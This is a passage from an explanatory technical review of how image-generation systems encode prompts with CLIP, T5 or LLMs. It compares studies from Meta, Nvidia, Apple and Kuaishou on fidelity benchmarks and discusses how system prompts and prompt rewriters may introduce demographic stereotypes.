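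To illustrate this, Ma and colleagues gave both models the same image caption. T5-XXL repeated the caption, while LLaMA continued it with unrelated text. This is suggestive but far from proof, because a model's output doesn't directly show what its vectors contain, and an LLM also has to keep track of a passage to continue it sensibly.

The other reason is causal attention, which prevents the encoding of each word from using the words after it. Ma and colleagues wrote 1,000 prompts such as "A green bench, a red car, a blue bowl, and a pink apple", generated four images for each, and had a question-answering model check every pair of adjective and noun. A pair's position in the prompt made little difference with T5, but with an LLM, pairs near the end were depicted less accurately.

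The bench-and-apple prompt has 13 words. "Green" is the second, so it can influence 12 of the 13 word vectors, while "pink" is the twelfth and can influence only two. Far more of the vectors the image model receives can therefore carry information about the green bench than about the pink apple. CLIP's attention is causal too, but Stable Diffusion's padding tokens reflect the whole prompt, which can partly compensate for this imbalance.

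### An instruction, a refiner and a second LLM

To address this, Ma and colleagues first instructed the LLM, in text placed before the prompt, to describe the image in terms of its objects' colours, shapes, sizes and so on. They also replaced the basic LLaMA with a version further trained to follow instructions about images.

A small trainable network called a refiner then processes the LLM's vectors. It has two transformer blocks without the causal restriction, so the vector at "bench" can take in information from "apple". A gate controls how much each layer of the refiner changes the vectors. The gate starts at zero, and its value depends on the noise level and the average of the LLM's vectors.

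The full design runs a second LLM, Qwen1.5-7B, alongside LLaMA. Each LLM has its own refiner, and another network lets the two sets of vectors attend to each other. The system then discards the instruction's vectors and passes the rest to the image model.

The table gives average attribute scores on T2I-CompBench, a test with short compositional prompts, and scores on DPG-Bench, which has long, dense ones. "Tuned" means LLaMA had the extra training with images.

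| Text encoder | T2I-CompBench | DPG-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| T5 | 48.82 | 73.56 |
| T5 with refiner | 49.52 | 74.63 |
| LLaMA | 38.72 | 66.15 |
| LLaMA with instruction | 38.47 | 65.84 |
| Tuned LLaMA | 44.22 | 71.81 |
| Tuned LLaMA with instruction | 48.41 | 73.45 |
| LLaMA with causal refiner | 45.84 | 71.01 |
| LLaMA with full-attention refiner | 54.02 | 77.08 |
| Tuned LLaMA with instruction and full-attention refiner | 56.79 | 78.62 |
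| Two tuned LLMs with the full design | 60.31 | 80.25 |

The instruction did not improve results with the basic LLaMA, which had not learned to follow instructions. Tuning the model raised the T2I-CompBench score by 5.5 points, and adding the instruction to the tuned model raised it by another 4.2. The paper's summary of its components attributes the whole 9.7-point gain to the instruction, which overstates the instruction's effect. The tuning combined images with instructions, so it is unclear which of the two helped.

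The refiner results are more informative because they roughly separate the two causes. A refiner with causal attention can't move information from later words to earlier ones, yet it raised LLaMA's score by 7.1 points. This gain probably comes from converting vectors built for next-token prediction into ones that suit an image model. Extra trainable layers alone don't explain it, since T5 gained only 0.7 points from a refiner. Removing the causal restriction from the refiner added another 8.2 points.

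These test models were small and were trained on about three million pictures, many captioned "a photo of" followed by an object's name. An image model trained on far more sentences might learn to do some of what the refiner does. Ma and colleagues also trained a 10-billion-parameter system with their full design on more than a billion image-text pairs. It scored 0.76 on GenEval, compared with 0.74 for a preference-tuned version of Stable Diffusion 3, but the two systems differ in much more than their encoders.

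All of these tests measure compositional fidelity. They show that a stronger language model isn't necessarily a better text encoder, but not whether LLaMA gave the images different associations than T5 did.

### Where the image model connects to the LLM

Developers have tried several ways of connecting language models to image models. ELLA (2024) leaves an existing image model unchanged and trains an adapter, a small network that turns a language model's vectors into ones the image model can use in place of CLIP's. This takes much less computation than training a new image model. It also preserves what the image model learned when trained with CLIP, including any tendency to draw nurses or botanists a certain way, so an adapter is a poor test of whether replacing CLIP changes those tendencies.

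Adapters don't necessarily overcome the weakness of LLMs either. Ma and colleagues cite LLM4GEN, another adapter system, which worked better with T5-XL than with 13-billion-parameter decoder-only LLMs, so its developers chose T5-XL.

Sana trains its diffusion transformer from the start to use the last-layer vectors of Gemma 2, an open LLM from Google. Lumina-Next uses another Gemma model in a similar way. Using the last layer is the simplest connection, but next-token training shapes that layer most directly. Ma and colleagues instead took vectors from the third-to-last block in their own system, and later experiments averaged the vectors of all layers.

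Playground v3 (2024) uses all the layers of Llama 3 8B instead of choosing one. Each block of its image model receives the vectors from the corresponding Llama layer, so the image model must have as many blocks as Llama has layers.

FLUX.2, the successor to FLUX.1, takes vectors from several layers of its language model and joins them end to end for each token. The image model can then learn which parts are useful. The system in *SeFi-Image* (2026) copies this approach. Its smallest version gives the image model 6,144 numbers per token, compared with 4,096 from T5 in FLUX.1.

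A vision-language model can use any of these connections. According to Park and colleagues, Qwen-Image and OmniGen2 encode prompts with Qwen2.5-VL, and FLUX.2 uses the LLM Mistral Small. Like CLIP but unlike T5, vision-language models are trained on images, so they may learn associations from pictures of people paired with words for their jobs.

These encoders are also convenient for editing, because they can read a picture and an instruction together. Alibaba's *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) explains how this works in a system that both generates and edits images. The encoder, Qwen3-VL, produces vectors $h_x$ for the input picture and $h_y$ for the text. The system then throws away $h_x$ and substitutes the picture's latent $\mathcal{E}_x$:

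$$h = \text{Concat}(\mathcal{E}_x, h_y)$$

The latent of the input picture preserves details that a vision-language model might lose, such as the exact pattern on a shirt. When the user only wants a new image, there is no input picture, so the image model conditions only on the text vectors.

### What the LLM reads before "a botanist"

Many LLM-based systems put a fixed system prompt before the user's words. Qwen-Image's prompt begins, "Describe the image by detailing the color, shape, size, texture, quantity, text", and also covers spatial relationships and the background. Ma and colleagues had used the same instruction a year earlier, but without the background. FLUX.2's prompt is an instruction to focus on objects, their attributes and their actions, and not to speculate. OmniGen2's is a single general sentence about being a helpful assistant that generates images.

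Sana's is much longer. If a user of Sana 1.5 types "a botanist", the LLM receives about 160 words of instructions and examples and then those two. In abbreviated form, the text is:

> Given a user prompt, generate an "Enhanced prompt" … User Prompt: a botanist

The omitted part instructs the LLM to add specific details about colours, shapes and textures to simple prompts. In its two worked examples, a sleeping cat becomes a fluffy white one on a sunny windowsill, and a busy street gains a double-decker bus and a diverse crowd.

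The LLM never writes the enhanced prompt. It processes the text once, and the system takes the vectors from inside the network without generating a word. But those vectors are different from the ones the LLM would produce for "a botanist" alone. Let $s_1, \ldots, s_m$ be the tokens of the system prompt and $u_1, \ldots, u_n$ those of the user's prompt. In simplified form, the attention step in one layer gives the user's token $u_i$ the vector

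$$a_i = \sum_{j=1}^{m} w_{ij}\,v(s_j) + \sum_{k=1}^{i} w_{ik}'\,v(u_k)$$

Here $v$ is a token's value vector, and the weights across both sums add up to one. Without the system prompt, the first sum is absent and the second has all the weight. When the prompt is included, "botanist" can take in information from the request for detail, the cat and the bus. The word's vector starts out the same in both cases, and the difference builds up from layer to layer.

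Because the language model's attention is causal, an instruction can change the vectors for "a botanist" only if it comes before those words. In T5, an instruction placed after them could also change their vectors, because attention runs in both directions.

An LLM instructed to add details to a text may anticipate the description it would write. For "a botanist", that description could include a lab coat, a greenhouse or "his" notebook, none of which is in the text, and the image model might then draw them. Park and colleagues argue that system prompts introduce demographic assumptions in this way.

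However, a system prompt doesn't have to skew the images. The *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026) describes an open system, released in October 2026, that applies the LLM's chat template (the fixed text that marks where a message begins and ends) to the captions during training. An image model trained this way learns from vectors that the surrounding text has already shifted. If a fixed instruction keeps different captions distinct, an ideal image model would still generate men and women in the same proportions as its training images.

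Like editing CLIP's embeddings, changing the instruction without retraining the image model can change the images even if the original instruction didn't cause the skew.

### Rewriting the prompt before encoding

Some systems really do write an enhanced prompt. A separate language model reads the user's words and produces a longer text, which then goes to the text encoder. In the notation used earlier, with $r$ for the rewriter and $s$ for the system prompt, the two procedures are

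$$x = g(f(u, s), \epsilon) \qquad \text{and} \qquad x = g(f(r(u), s), \epsilon)$$

The source of a stereotype is easier to trace when a rewriter changes the user's words than when a system prompt changes their vectors, because the rewritten text can be read. For example, when Park and colleagues had an LLM expand the prompt "a home health aide", it described a woman in her late 40s.

Qwen-Image-2.0 has both a vision-language encoder and a prompt rewriter based on a different model, Qwen3.5-9B. To train the rewriter, its developers had an LLM turn detailed image descriptions into short, casual prompts by removing details such as lighting, texture and background. The rewriter learned to turn the short prompts back into detailed descriptions. In a second stage, it produced several rewrites of a prompt, a frozen image generator made an image from each one, and the training rewarded rewrites whose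 images were attractive and matched the request.

This procedure could also teach the rewriter associations. If the shortened prompts left out a person's gender and most of the original descriptions of botanists mentioned a man, the rewriter would learn to describe botanists as men. The report's examples of removed details don't include gender, so this is only a possibility. Replacing the text encoder, Qwen3-VL, with T5 would not affect such an association.

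MOSS-Image has GPT-6, a closed model from OpenAI, plan the picture. GPT-6 can look up facts and reference images, and it writes a specification that lists the objects, the exact wording of any text, and the position of each element. The text encoder receives this specification instead of the original request. FLUX.2 also offers optional prompt rewriting. Anyone comparing finished systems therefore needs to report whether rewriting was on.

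### Encoders in the newest open systems

Most of the open systems from 2026 for which developers have described the encoder use a model from Alibaba's Qwen family.

| System | Date | Text encoder | How the prompt reaches the image model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-2.0 | May 2026 | Qwen3-VL | Text vectors and image latents in one sequence |
| SeFi-Image | June 2026 | Qwen3-VL, 2B or 4B | Several layers joined for each token |
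| i1 | June 2026 | T5Gemma-2B | Through an adapter |
| MOSS-Image | October 2026 | Qwen3.5-9B | Last layer, through an adapter with two transformer blocks |

A small version of FLUX.2 also uses a Qwen model. *ImageTTS* (2026), which adapts that version to produce speech, describes its encoder as a frozen Qwen3 with a trained layer that projects Qwen3's vectors into the image model.

The reasons developers give mostly concern fidelity. *SeFi-Image* lists long prompts, relationships between objects, counting, spatial reasoning, Chinese as well as English, written text and rare concepts. The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* adds that vision-language models have knowledge of the world, which helps a system follow instructions. That benefit is hard to separate from the risk of stereotypes, because a system fills in what the prompt omits both when it uses the knowledge that a botanist probably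 has plants nearby and when it assumes that the botanist is probably a man.

Language models have the clear practical advantage of accepting longer prompts. MOSS-Image accepts up to 4,096 text tokens and Qwen-Image-2.0 about a thousand. CLIP accepts 77, which is too few for a poster's layout specification.

*i1* (2026) is an exception to the move towards decoder-only models. It compared several encoders and found that both decoder-only LLMs and encoder-decoder models like T5 can be competitive. It uses T5Gemma-2B, an encoder-decoder model that Google derived from its Gemma LLMs, because it was among the strongest tested. The paper also tested adding a second encoder and concluded that much of the benefit may come from the extra adapter rather than the second encoder's information. Similarly, a causal refiner alone gave LLaMA almost half of its improvement, so the trainable layers between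 the encoder and the image model can matter as much as the choice of encoder.

The text encoder can now be larger than the image model. Stable Diffusion's image model had about seven times as many parameters as its text encoder, but MOSS-Image pairs a 9-billion-parameter encoder with a 5-billion-parameter image model. Advertised sizes usually exclude the encoder, as MOSS-Image's "5B" does. Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba claims new Qwen Image 2.1 AI model beats Google Nano Banana* reports 7 billion parameters for Qwen Image 2.1, but that figure covers only the part that generates the image.

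An LLM encoder doesn't guarantee accurate results. The MOSS-Image team measured how much of a long requested text appears in the image. For the shortest English texts in the test, MOSS-Image reproduced 98.0% of the text and FLUX.2 reproduced 34.1%, although both use LLMs as encoders. The team tested MOSS-Image without its GPT-6 rewriter, so the rewriter doesn't explain the gap.

Training data may explain part of it. In an early experiment, the same team trained two otherwise identical image models with a small Qwen encoder, one on about 1.2 billion images and the other on the 43% of them that passed extra filters for watermarks, brightness and similar properties. Filtering the images, with no change to the encoder, lowered the score for written text from 0.52 to 0.12, while the overall GenEval score fell only from 0.65 to 0.62. Stable Diffusion 3 had needed T5 most for written text.

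Qwen-Image-2.0's developers still use CLIP to remove training pairs whose image and caption match poorly, as Nvidia did for eDiff-I. The associations CLIP learned between images and text could therefore still affect the training data.

The newest designs may not have a separate text encoder. On 25 November 2026, Nvidia released the weights of Nemotron-Labs-Image-30B-A3B, which generates visual tokens one after another and then decodes them into pixels (凤凰网, *英伟达开放Nemotron-Labs-Image-30B-A3B权重，完整框架部分评测超GPT Image 2*, 2026). If the same network also reads the prompt, as in many systems of this type, researchers can't replace the text encoder alone.

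OpenAI and Google don't appear to have disclosed how GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana Pro, two of the leading closed systems, encode prompts. Outsiders can count the men and women these systems draw for "a botanist", but they can't tell whether the ratio comes from an encoder, a hidden step that rewrites the prompt, or the training images.

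## 2023–2025: Experiments that change only the text encoder

Imagen's developers had compared CLIP and T5 by training otherwise identical image models on each encoder's vectors. Between 2023 and 2025, researchers at Meta, Nvidia, Apple and the Chinese video company Kuaishou published similar comparisons, though some changed more than the encoder. In the later studies, an LLM worked better as a text encoder when the image model received vectors from several of the LLM's layers instead of only the last. The results conflict on whether T5 is better than CLIP.

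### Meta's generators with CLIP and T5

Rambhatla and Misra (2023) compared four generators in *SelfEval*, two with a CLIP text encoder and two with T5-XXL. One of each pair works directly on pixels and the other on latents, as Stable Diffusion does. Human raters saw an image from a CLIP generator next to one from a T5 generator and judged which matched the prompt. The table gives the number of clear preferences among 250 prompts for each skill.

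| Clear preferences | Pixels, CLIP | Pixels, T5 | Latents, CLIP | Latents, T5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute binding | 24 | 117 | 14 | 140 |
| Colour | 29 | 42 | 27 | 69 |
| Counting | 41 | 69 | 11 | 140 |
| Shape | 30 | 7 | 25 | 48 |
| Spatial relations | 19 | 72 | 21 | 73 |

T5 won nine of the ten comparisons, some by a wide margin, but the encoder may not be the only reason. Rambhatla and Misra trained both pixel generators on the same images for two million steps. However, the one with CLIP follows DALL-E 2's design and has 4.2 billion parameters, while the one with T5 follows Imagen's and has 7.5 billion. The latent generator with CLIP is an existing open model with its own training images.

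The main aim of the study was a measure of fidelity that doesn't rely on a second model such as CLIP. The generator receives a real photograph $x_0$ and several captions, and the test is whether it finds the photograph most probable under the right caption. Each caption $c$ gets the score

$$S(c) = \sum_{n=1}^{N}\left[\log p(x_T^n) + \sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_{t-1}^n \mid x_t^n, c)\right]$$

Here $x_t^n$ is the photograph after $t$ steps of added noise, and the inner sum covers the probabilities the generator assigns to each step back towards the photograph. Rambhatla and Misra used 100 steps and ten samples of noise. T5 generators also did better on most skills by this measure, but only slightly. On attribute binding, where guessing would score 50%, the pixel generators scored 50.4% with CLIP and 53.3% with T5.

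Rambhatla and Misra also found a bias in CLIP score that matters for later comparisons. They scored two latent generators that used different CLIP text encoders, and each ranked higher when the score used its own version of CLIP. CLIP score disagreed with the human raters in two of the ten comparisons with T5, and both times it ranked the generator with CLIP higher.

### Nvidia's 27 image models

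Wang and colleagues came much closer to changing only the encoder. They trained 27 image models with 12 text encoders: CLIP, T5-XXL, seven LLMs, and three LLMs further trained to produce embeddings for search. Every image model uses the Stable Diffusion 2 U-Net design, with about 866 million parameters. Each trained for 800,000 steps of 2,048 images, drawn from the same 46 million image-text pairs, so it saw each picture about 36 times. A small added layer converts every encoder's vectors to the same length. Depending on the encoder, this layer has 1.0 to 4.2 million parameters, too few to matter much.

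The table gives average VQAScores on GenAI-Bench, first with vectors from the encoder's last layer and then with a normalised average of all its layers.

| Text encoder | Parameters | Last layer | Normalised average |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-H/14 | 354 million | 0.622 | not tested |
| T5-XXL | 4.7 billion | 0.741 | 0.747 |
| Qwen2 | 7 billion | 0.683 | 0.740 |
| Mistral-7B | 7 billion | 0.675 | 0.769 |
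| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 0.675 | 0.744 |
| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 0.710 | 0.753 |
| gte-Qwen2 (for search) | 7 billion | 0.482 | 0.654 |
| sfr-Mistral (for search) | 7 billion | 0.710 | 0.750 |
| bge-Gemma2 (for search) | 9 billion | 0.737 | 0.789 |

With last-layer vectors, none of the LLMs beat T5, although some have almost twice as many parameters. Ma and colleagues had found the same for LLaMA 3 in 2024. CLIP did worse than every LLM except gte-Qwen2.

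Larger models scored higher within the same family. Gemma 2 scored 0.640 with 2 billion parameters and 0.710 with 9 billion, and Qwen2 scored 0.655 with 1.5 billion and 0.683 with 7 billion. T5 has about 13 times as many parameters as this CLIP encoder, and the study included no smaller T5, so its comparison of CLIP and T5 has the same weakness as Imagen's.

Wang and colleagues may also have put CLIP at a disadvantage by taking its vectors from the last layer. Imagen's developers had used the second-to-last layer.

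### Why averaging layers helps an LLM

Wang and colleagues trained separate image models on single layers of Mistral-7B to find which layers hold the most useful information for image generation. The last layer scored 0.675, the one before it 0.710, and the 15th, near the middle, 0.725. The first scored only 0.375, probably because its vectors contain little or no information from the surrounding words. No single layer they tried reached T5's 0.741.

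They then combined all the layers. If $h_i$ is a token's vector at layer $i$ and there are $N$ layers, the image model receives

$$c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\text{LayerNorm}(h_i), \qquad \text{LayerNorm}(h) = \frac{h - \text{mean}(h)}{\text{std}(h)}$$

Each layer's vector is normalised using its own mean and standard deviation, so all the vectors have the same scale before averaging. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain in *GRAN-TED* that in most modern LLMs the vectors get longer from layer to layer, so the late layers dominate a plain average. If a token's vector has length 10 in a middle layer and 90 in a late one, the late layer contributes about 90% of the sum, whereas normalising gives both layers equal weight. For Mistral, a plain average scored 0.731, hardly better than the 15th layer alone, and the normalised average scored 0.769.

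T5 gained only 0.006 from the same procedure. Wang and colleagues suggest that T5's later layers build on the earlier ones, while an LLM's later layers specialise in predicting the next token. The way the two models use their layers supports this. During training, T5's decoder receives only the encoder's last layer, so that layer must contain all the information the decoder needs about a passage. In an LLM, each token can attend to earlier tokens at every layer. Information about "red" can therefore influence later tokens from a middle layer, and the last layer can discard it once it no longer helps to predict the next token.

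### Gains by skill

GenAI-Bench's labels break the averages down by skill. "Differentiation" means distinguishing between similar things, and "universality" covers statements about every member of a group.

| VQAScore | CLIP, last layer | T5, last layer | Mistral, last layer | Mistral, averaged | bge-Gemma2, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes | 0.612 | 0.737 | 0.667 | 0.774 | 0.787 |
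| Spatial relations | 0.608 | 0.741 | 0.665 | 0.780 | 0.782 |
| Counting | 0.529 | 0.677 | 0.576 | 0.699 | 0.745 |
| Comparison | 0.522 | 0.717 | 0.556 | 0.716 | 0.776 |
| Differentiation | 0.425 | 0.675 | 0.526 | 0.706 | 0.744 |
| Negation | 0.480 | 0.599 | 0.524 | 0.630 | 0.712 |
| Universality | 0.632 | 0.757 | 0.726 | 0.789 | 0.810 |

Averaging improved Mistral most on differentiation (by 0.180) and comparison (by 0.160). One test prompt describes a larger gorilla handing a banana to a smaller mechanical monkey. With last-layer vectors, the system drew a gorilla with robotic features and no monkey, and its attention for the word "monkey" fell on the gorilla. With averaged vectors, it drew both animals. Another prompt describes yellow tomatoes on a vine "except the largest which is red". Averaging produced the right colours, but neither version made the red tomato larger than the others.

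Most of Mistral's improvement on these skills only closed the gap between its last layer and T5. With averaged embeddings, Mistral leads T5 by 0.02 to 0.04 on most skills, including simple ones such as attributes, but has no lead on comparison. Wang and colleagues' conclusion that averaged embeddings beat T5 on every skill holds for bge-Gemma2 but not quite for Mistral.

bge-Gemma2 did especially well on negation, beating T5 by 0.113. Plain Gemma 2 of the same size scored 0.651 on negation with averaged layers, compared with 0.712 for bge-Gemma2, so the extra training for search appears to have helped. This may be because a search engine has to distinguish pages about rooms with a balcony from pages about rooms without one. But the same kind of training doesn't reliably help. With averaged layers, sfr-Mistral did worse than Mistral, and gte-Qwen2 did much worse than Qwen2. Wang and colleagues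 suspect that training a model to produce one good pooled vector can make its token vectors less informative. They also gave the image model the pooled vectors of bge-Gemma2 and sfr-Mistral, much as SDXL does with CLIP's. The average score didn't change for bge-Gemma2 and fell from 0.710 to 0.698 for sfr-Mistral.

Negation was the weakest skill for every version in the table except CLIP, which did worse on differentiation. A prompt such as "a dog without a sweater" still contains the word "sweater", and captions rarely mention what a picture doesn't show.

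### Guidance, longer prompts and the choice of scorer

The exact sizes of these gaps in the Nvidia study are uncertain because guidance can affect VQAScore more than the encoder does, and the single guidance weight that Wang and colleagues used may not suit every encoder equally well. They plotted scores at different weights only for T5 and averaged Mistral, so some of the smaller differences between other encoders might disappear if each had its best setting.

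Changing the random seed shifts a score by up to about 0.004. Llama 3's lead over T5 (0.744 to 0.741) could therefore come from the seed alone, but bge-Gemma2's lead is too large for that. However, the 27 image models all have different configurations, so the study doesn't show how much two training runs with the same encoder would differ.

Wang and colleagues also had an LLM, Gemma 2, rewrite the test prompts to resemble the training captions, which they had lengthened in a similar way. They told it to write 15 to 80 words, preferably starting with the original prompt and then adding details. The longest results exceed CLIP's limit of 77 tokens, so CLIP can lose the end of a description. The loss may not be severe, because the original request normally comes first.

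Rewriting can also make a prompt easier to interpret. In the tomato example, Gemma 2 added that the largest tomato, "a vibrant red, hangs heavy on the vine" and contrasts with the yellow fruit around it. An encoder that misinterpreted "except" could still get the colors right from this sentence. The scores therefore describe how encoders perform on prompts rewritten by an LLM, and the gaps between encoders might be different with short, unrewritten prompts.

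The choice of scorer has the clearest effect on CLIP. When Wang and colleagues repeated the evaluation with the original VQAScore model instead of GPT-4o, CLIP scored 0.761 and T5 0.795, which reduced the gap from 0.119 to 0.034. The original scorer shrinks all differences somewhat, but T5's lead over gte-Qwen2, the worst encoder, fell only from 0.259 to 0.198. Averaged Mistral's lead over T5 fell from 0.028 to 0.004. Wang and colleagues consider GPT-4o's scores closer to how people perceive the images.

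### Apple's result in favour of CLIP

Chen, Qian and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion about CLIP and T5 in *DiT-Air*. This Apple study is mainly about the design of diffusion transformers, but it also swaps text encoders in a small image model with 321 million parameters. The image model processes text vectors and image patches in one sequence and also receives a pooled text embedding. It was trained on 1.5 billion image-text pairs, and a captioning model generated nine in ten of the captions.

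The encoders were T5-XXL, an Apple LLM with about 2.8 billion parameters, and an Apple version of CLIP with 335 million. Unlike the usual CLIP, this one has bidirectional attention, as T5 does, and its pooled embedding is the average of all the token vectors instead of the vector at the end of the text. Chen and colleagues also trained a version with the usual causal attention and pooling.

The table combines the main comparison with two results from more detailed tests. PickScore is a version of CLIP score based on users' preferences between images.

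| Text encoder | Validation loss | FID | CLIP score | PickScore | GenEval | T2I-CompBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, bidirectional | 0.428 | 16.0 | 32.8 | 20.3 | 0.704 | 51.4 |
| CLIP, causal | 0.429 | 16.4 | 32.8 | 20.2 | 0.683 | 50.6 |
| LLM, last layer | 0.427 | 16.0 | 32.0 | 20.1 | 0.726 | 48.6 |
| LLM, two middle layers | 0.427 | 15.9 | 32.3 | 20.2 | 0.730 | 50.7 |
| T5-XXL | 0.424 | 17.5 | 31.8 | 20.0 | 0.653 | 48.0 |

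The two versions of CLIP performed about equally well at classifying photographs and matching them to captions, but the bidirectional one led to better generated images. Chen and colleagues attribute this to its attention being more compatible with the diffusion transformer's. The pooling could also be responsible. When the pooled embedding is an average over all tokens, the contrastive loss acts directly on every token vector, which removes one suspected cause of CLIP's trouble with attributes.

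In the main comparison, which used the LLM's last layer, bidirectional CLIP scored best on most benchmarks and the LLM led only on GenEval. The choice of layers mattered, as it did for Nvidia. With vectors from the layers halfway and three quarters of the way through the network, the LLM beat CLIP on GenEval, was almost level on T2I-CompBench and had a slightly lower FID. The case for CLIP over the LLM is therefore quite weak, since CLIP's clearest remaining advantage was in CLIP score and PickScore, which are both based on CLIP.

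CLIP's advantage over T5 is harder to dismiss. T5 came last on every benchmark in the table, even though it had the lowest validation loss (the average error of the image model's predictions on held-out images).

A model can have a low loss and still score poorly on benchmarks because the loss averages errors over the whole image and all noise levels, so a third apple where the caption mentions two may add very little to it. The held-out captions presumably resemble the training captions, which are mostly machine-written and detailed, whereas GenEval's prompts are short. T5 may have helped the image model with the details of long captions but not with placing two objects correctly. The differences in loss are also tiny, about 1% between T5 and CLIP.

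For their largest system, Chen and colleagues combined bidirectional CLIP with the LLM. Fine-tuning the system on selected images and then with a model of human preferences raised its GenEval score from 0.742 to 0.829. This 0.087 gain is larger than the gap between any two encoders in the table, so someone comparing finished systems could easily attribute the effect of tuning to the encoder.

### Why T5 won at Nvidia and lost at Apple

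| | Wang and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Image model | U-Net, 866 million parameters | Diffusion transformer, 321 million |
| Training pairs | 46 million, each seen about 36 times | 1.5 billion, each seen about 3 times |
| CLIP text encoder | 354 million parameters, last layer | 335 million, trained by Apple |
| Test prompts | Expanded to between 15 and 80 words | Mostly short on GenEval and T2I-CompBench |
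| Guidance weight | 7.0 | 7.5 |

The size of the CLIP encoder can't explain the disagreement, because the two CLIP encoders were almost the same size. Bidirectional attention isn't enough to explain it either, since Apple's causal CLIP also beat T5. Apple may have trained a better CLIP, but that would not explain why T5 did so much worse than the LLM on GenEval.

The size of the image model fits the evidence better. In the Imagen experiments, T5 matched CLIP with image models of 300 million parameters and outperformed it with models of a billion. Apple's image models had 321 million parameters and Nvidia's had 866 million. CLIP learned its vectors together with pictures, so an image model may need less capacity to use them than to use T5's, which come from text alone. This pattern rests on only a few comparisons, and Imagen's developers used easier prompts for the smaller models. Chen and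 colleagues trained image models of up to 8 billion parameters for other purposes, but they compared encoders only at the small size.

T5 was also most useful for long, detailed prompts in eDiff-I and Stable Diffusion 3, so Nvidia's expanded prompts probably suit it better than GenEval's short ones. But prompt length can't be the only factor, because T5 beat CLIP on DrawBench, where many prompts are short.

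The metrics probably account for part of the disagreement. Rambhatla and Misra showed that CLIP score can favour a system built on CLIP, and the gap in the Nvidia study shrank by more than two thirds under another scorer. But T5 trailed CLIP by 0.051 on GenEval, which relies on an object detector. Running Apple's image models on Nvidia's prompts, and vice versa, would show how much of the disagreement comes from the evaluation rather than the models.

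### Predicting the result without training an image model

Experiments that swap text encoders take a lot of compute. Nvidia's 27 image models took roughly 145,000 processor-hours to train. Li and colleagues, at Peking University and Kuaishou, tried to use a text-only test to predict how well an encoder would work.

Li and colleagues' test, TED-6K, has 6,641 questions. Each consists of a detailed caption, one true statement about the scene and several false ones, often with nearly the same wording. A small network with two attention layers turns the encoder's token vectors into a single vector for each text. Li and colleagues train this network separately for each encoder, on 500,000 pairs of captions that describe the same image or video. The encoder gets a question right if the caption's vector is closer to the true statement's vector than to any false statement's vector. The test itself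 takes about four minutes, compared with 50 hours to train one of their image models.

To check the predictions, they trained a two-billion-parameter diffusion transformer with each of eight encoder settings. The table shows some of the generated images' GenAI-Bench scores, out of 100.

| Text encoder | TED-6K | GenAI-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| UMT5-XXL, last layer | 44.60 | 54.67 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, last layer | 53.05 | 71.15 |
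| Qwen3-8B, last layer | 53.62 | 72.42 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaged | 55.99 | 75.51 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, averaged | 56.81 | 76.17 |
| GRAN-TED | 57.42 | 77.41 |

The correlation between the two scores was 0.99 across all eight settings. It is still about 0.96 without UMT5, a multilingual relative of T5 that scored far below the rest, so the high correlation doesn't depend on that outlier. The text test therefore seems to rank LLMs and vision-language models well. None of the settings used CLIP, so these results don't show whether the test would predict CLIP's performance.

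Averaging layers also improved the images. With Qwen2.5-VL, the score was 4.4 points higher using the normalised average of the layers than using only the last layer. This test used a vision-language model as the encoder and a different type of image model from Nvidia's.

GRAN-TED, the encoder that gives the paper its name, goes a step further. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on questions about images and videos and replaced the equal weights of the average with learned ones:

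$$c = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\alpha_i\,\text{LayerNorm}(h_i), \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{w_i}}{\sum_j e^{w_j}}$$

The weights $w_i$ train together with the image model. When they kept changing throughout training, the image model had to keep adapting to new text vectors, and the score for unmodified Qwen3-VL fell from 76.17 to 75.94. When Li and colleagues froze the weights after two thirds of training, the score rose to 77.01. Fine-tuning the encoder added only another 0.4 points.

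UMT5's result makes the evidence on T5 even less clear. In the Nvidia study, T5 did better than every LLM with last-layer vectors. Here UMT5 did much worse than all of them. The two encoders are different models, and covering many languages may have made UMT5 less accurate in English. Training length could also matter, since Li and colleagues trained each image model on about 74 million examples, less than a twentieth of Nvidia's 1.6 billion. An encoder whose vectors are hard for an image model to use would do badly in a short run, even if the vectors contain all the necessary information.

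The text test may have the same weakness, because its small network gets only one pass through its training data. If so, it measures how easily a network can extract a prompt's meaning, and it might predict the results of short training runs better than those of long ones. Averaging layers raised UMT5's TED-6K score from 44.60 to 51.41, which would suggest much better images, but averaging T5's layers hardly improved the images in Nvidia's experiments. Li and colleagues didn't train an image model with the averaged UMT5 vectors.

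They also compared LLMs with vision-language models on the text test and found that training with images generally helped, even though the test contains no images. In Apple's results, the vision-language model scored lower than the text-only LLM on GenEval (0.700 against 0.726) but slightly higher on T2I-CompBench (49.2 against 48.6).

### Associations in these studies

None of the four studies measured demographic or other inherited associations. Rambhatla and Misra, Wang et al., and Chen et al. evaluated how well images match their prompts, and Chen et al. also measured general image quality. Li et al. tested whether vectors preserve what a caption states.

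The Nvidia models would be well suited to the missing experiment on whether the text encoder affects gender skew, because they were trained on the same images and captions and differ almost only in the encoder. Generating a hundred images for each of several professions and counting the men and women would take very little computation compared with the training. If CLIP, T5 and Mistral gave similar proportions, the shared image data would be the likely source of the skew.

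The TED-6K procedure could hide some associations. One training example for its small network pairs two captions of the same man, one describing him as "middle-aged" and the other as "likely in his 20s or 30s". The network learns to give both captions similar vectors, so it may learn to ignore age.

Machine-written captions could also change how much the encoder matters. In theory, an encoder's associations have the most influence on prompts that are rare in the training data. Captioning models often include the gender, age and ethnicity of the people they describe, as in both captions in that example. If most training captions for botanists include gender, the caption "a botanist" alone becomes unusual, and the image model has to rely on captions with similar embeddings. The encoder then helps determine whether the image model treats "a botanist" more like "a male botanist" or "a female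 botanist", even when the profession is common in the training data.

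## 2025–2026: Are LLM-based systems more stereotyped?

Park and colleagues studied six systems and concluded that LLM-based systems are more biased than older ones and that system prompts are a primary cause. In their opening example, the prompt is "a botanist". Systems with CLIP and T5 generated a mixed group of people, while LLM-based systems generated people who mostly shared a gender and an ethnicity.

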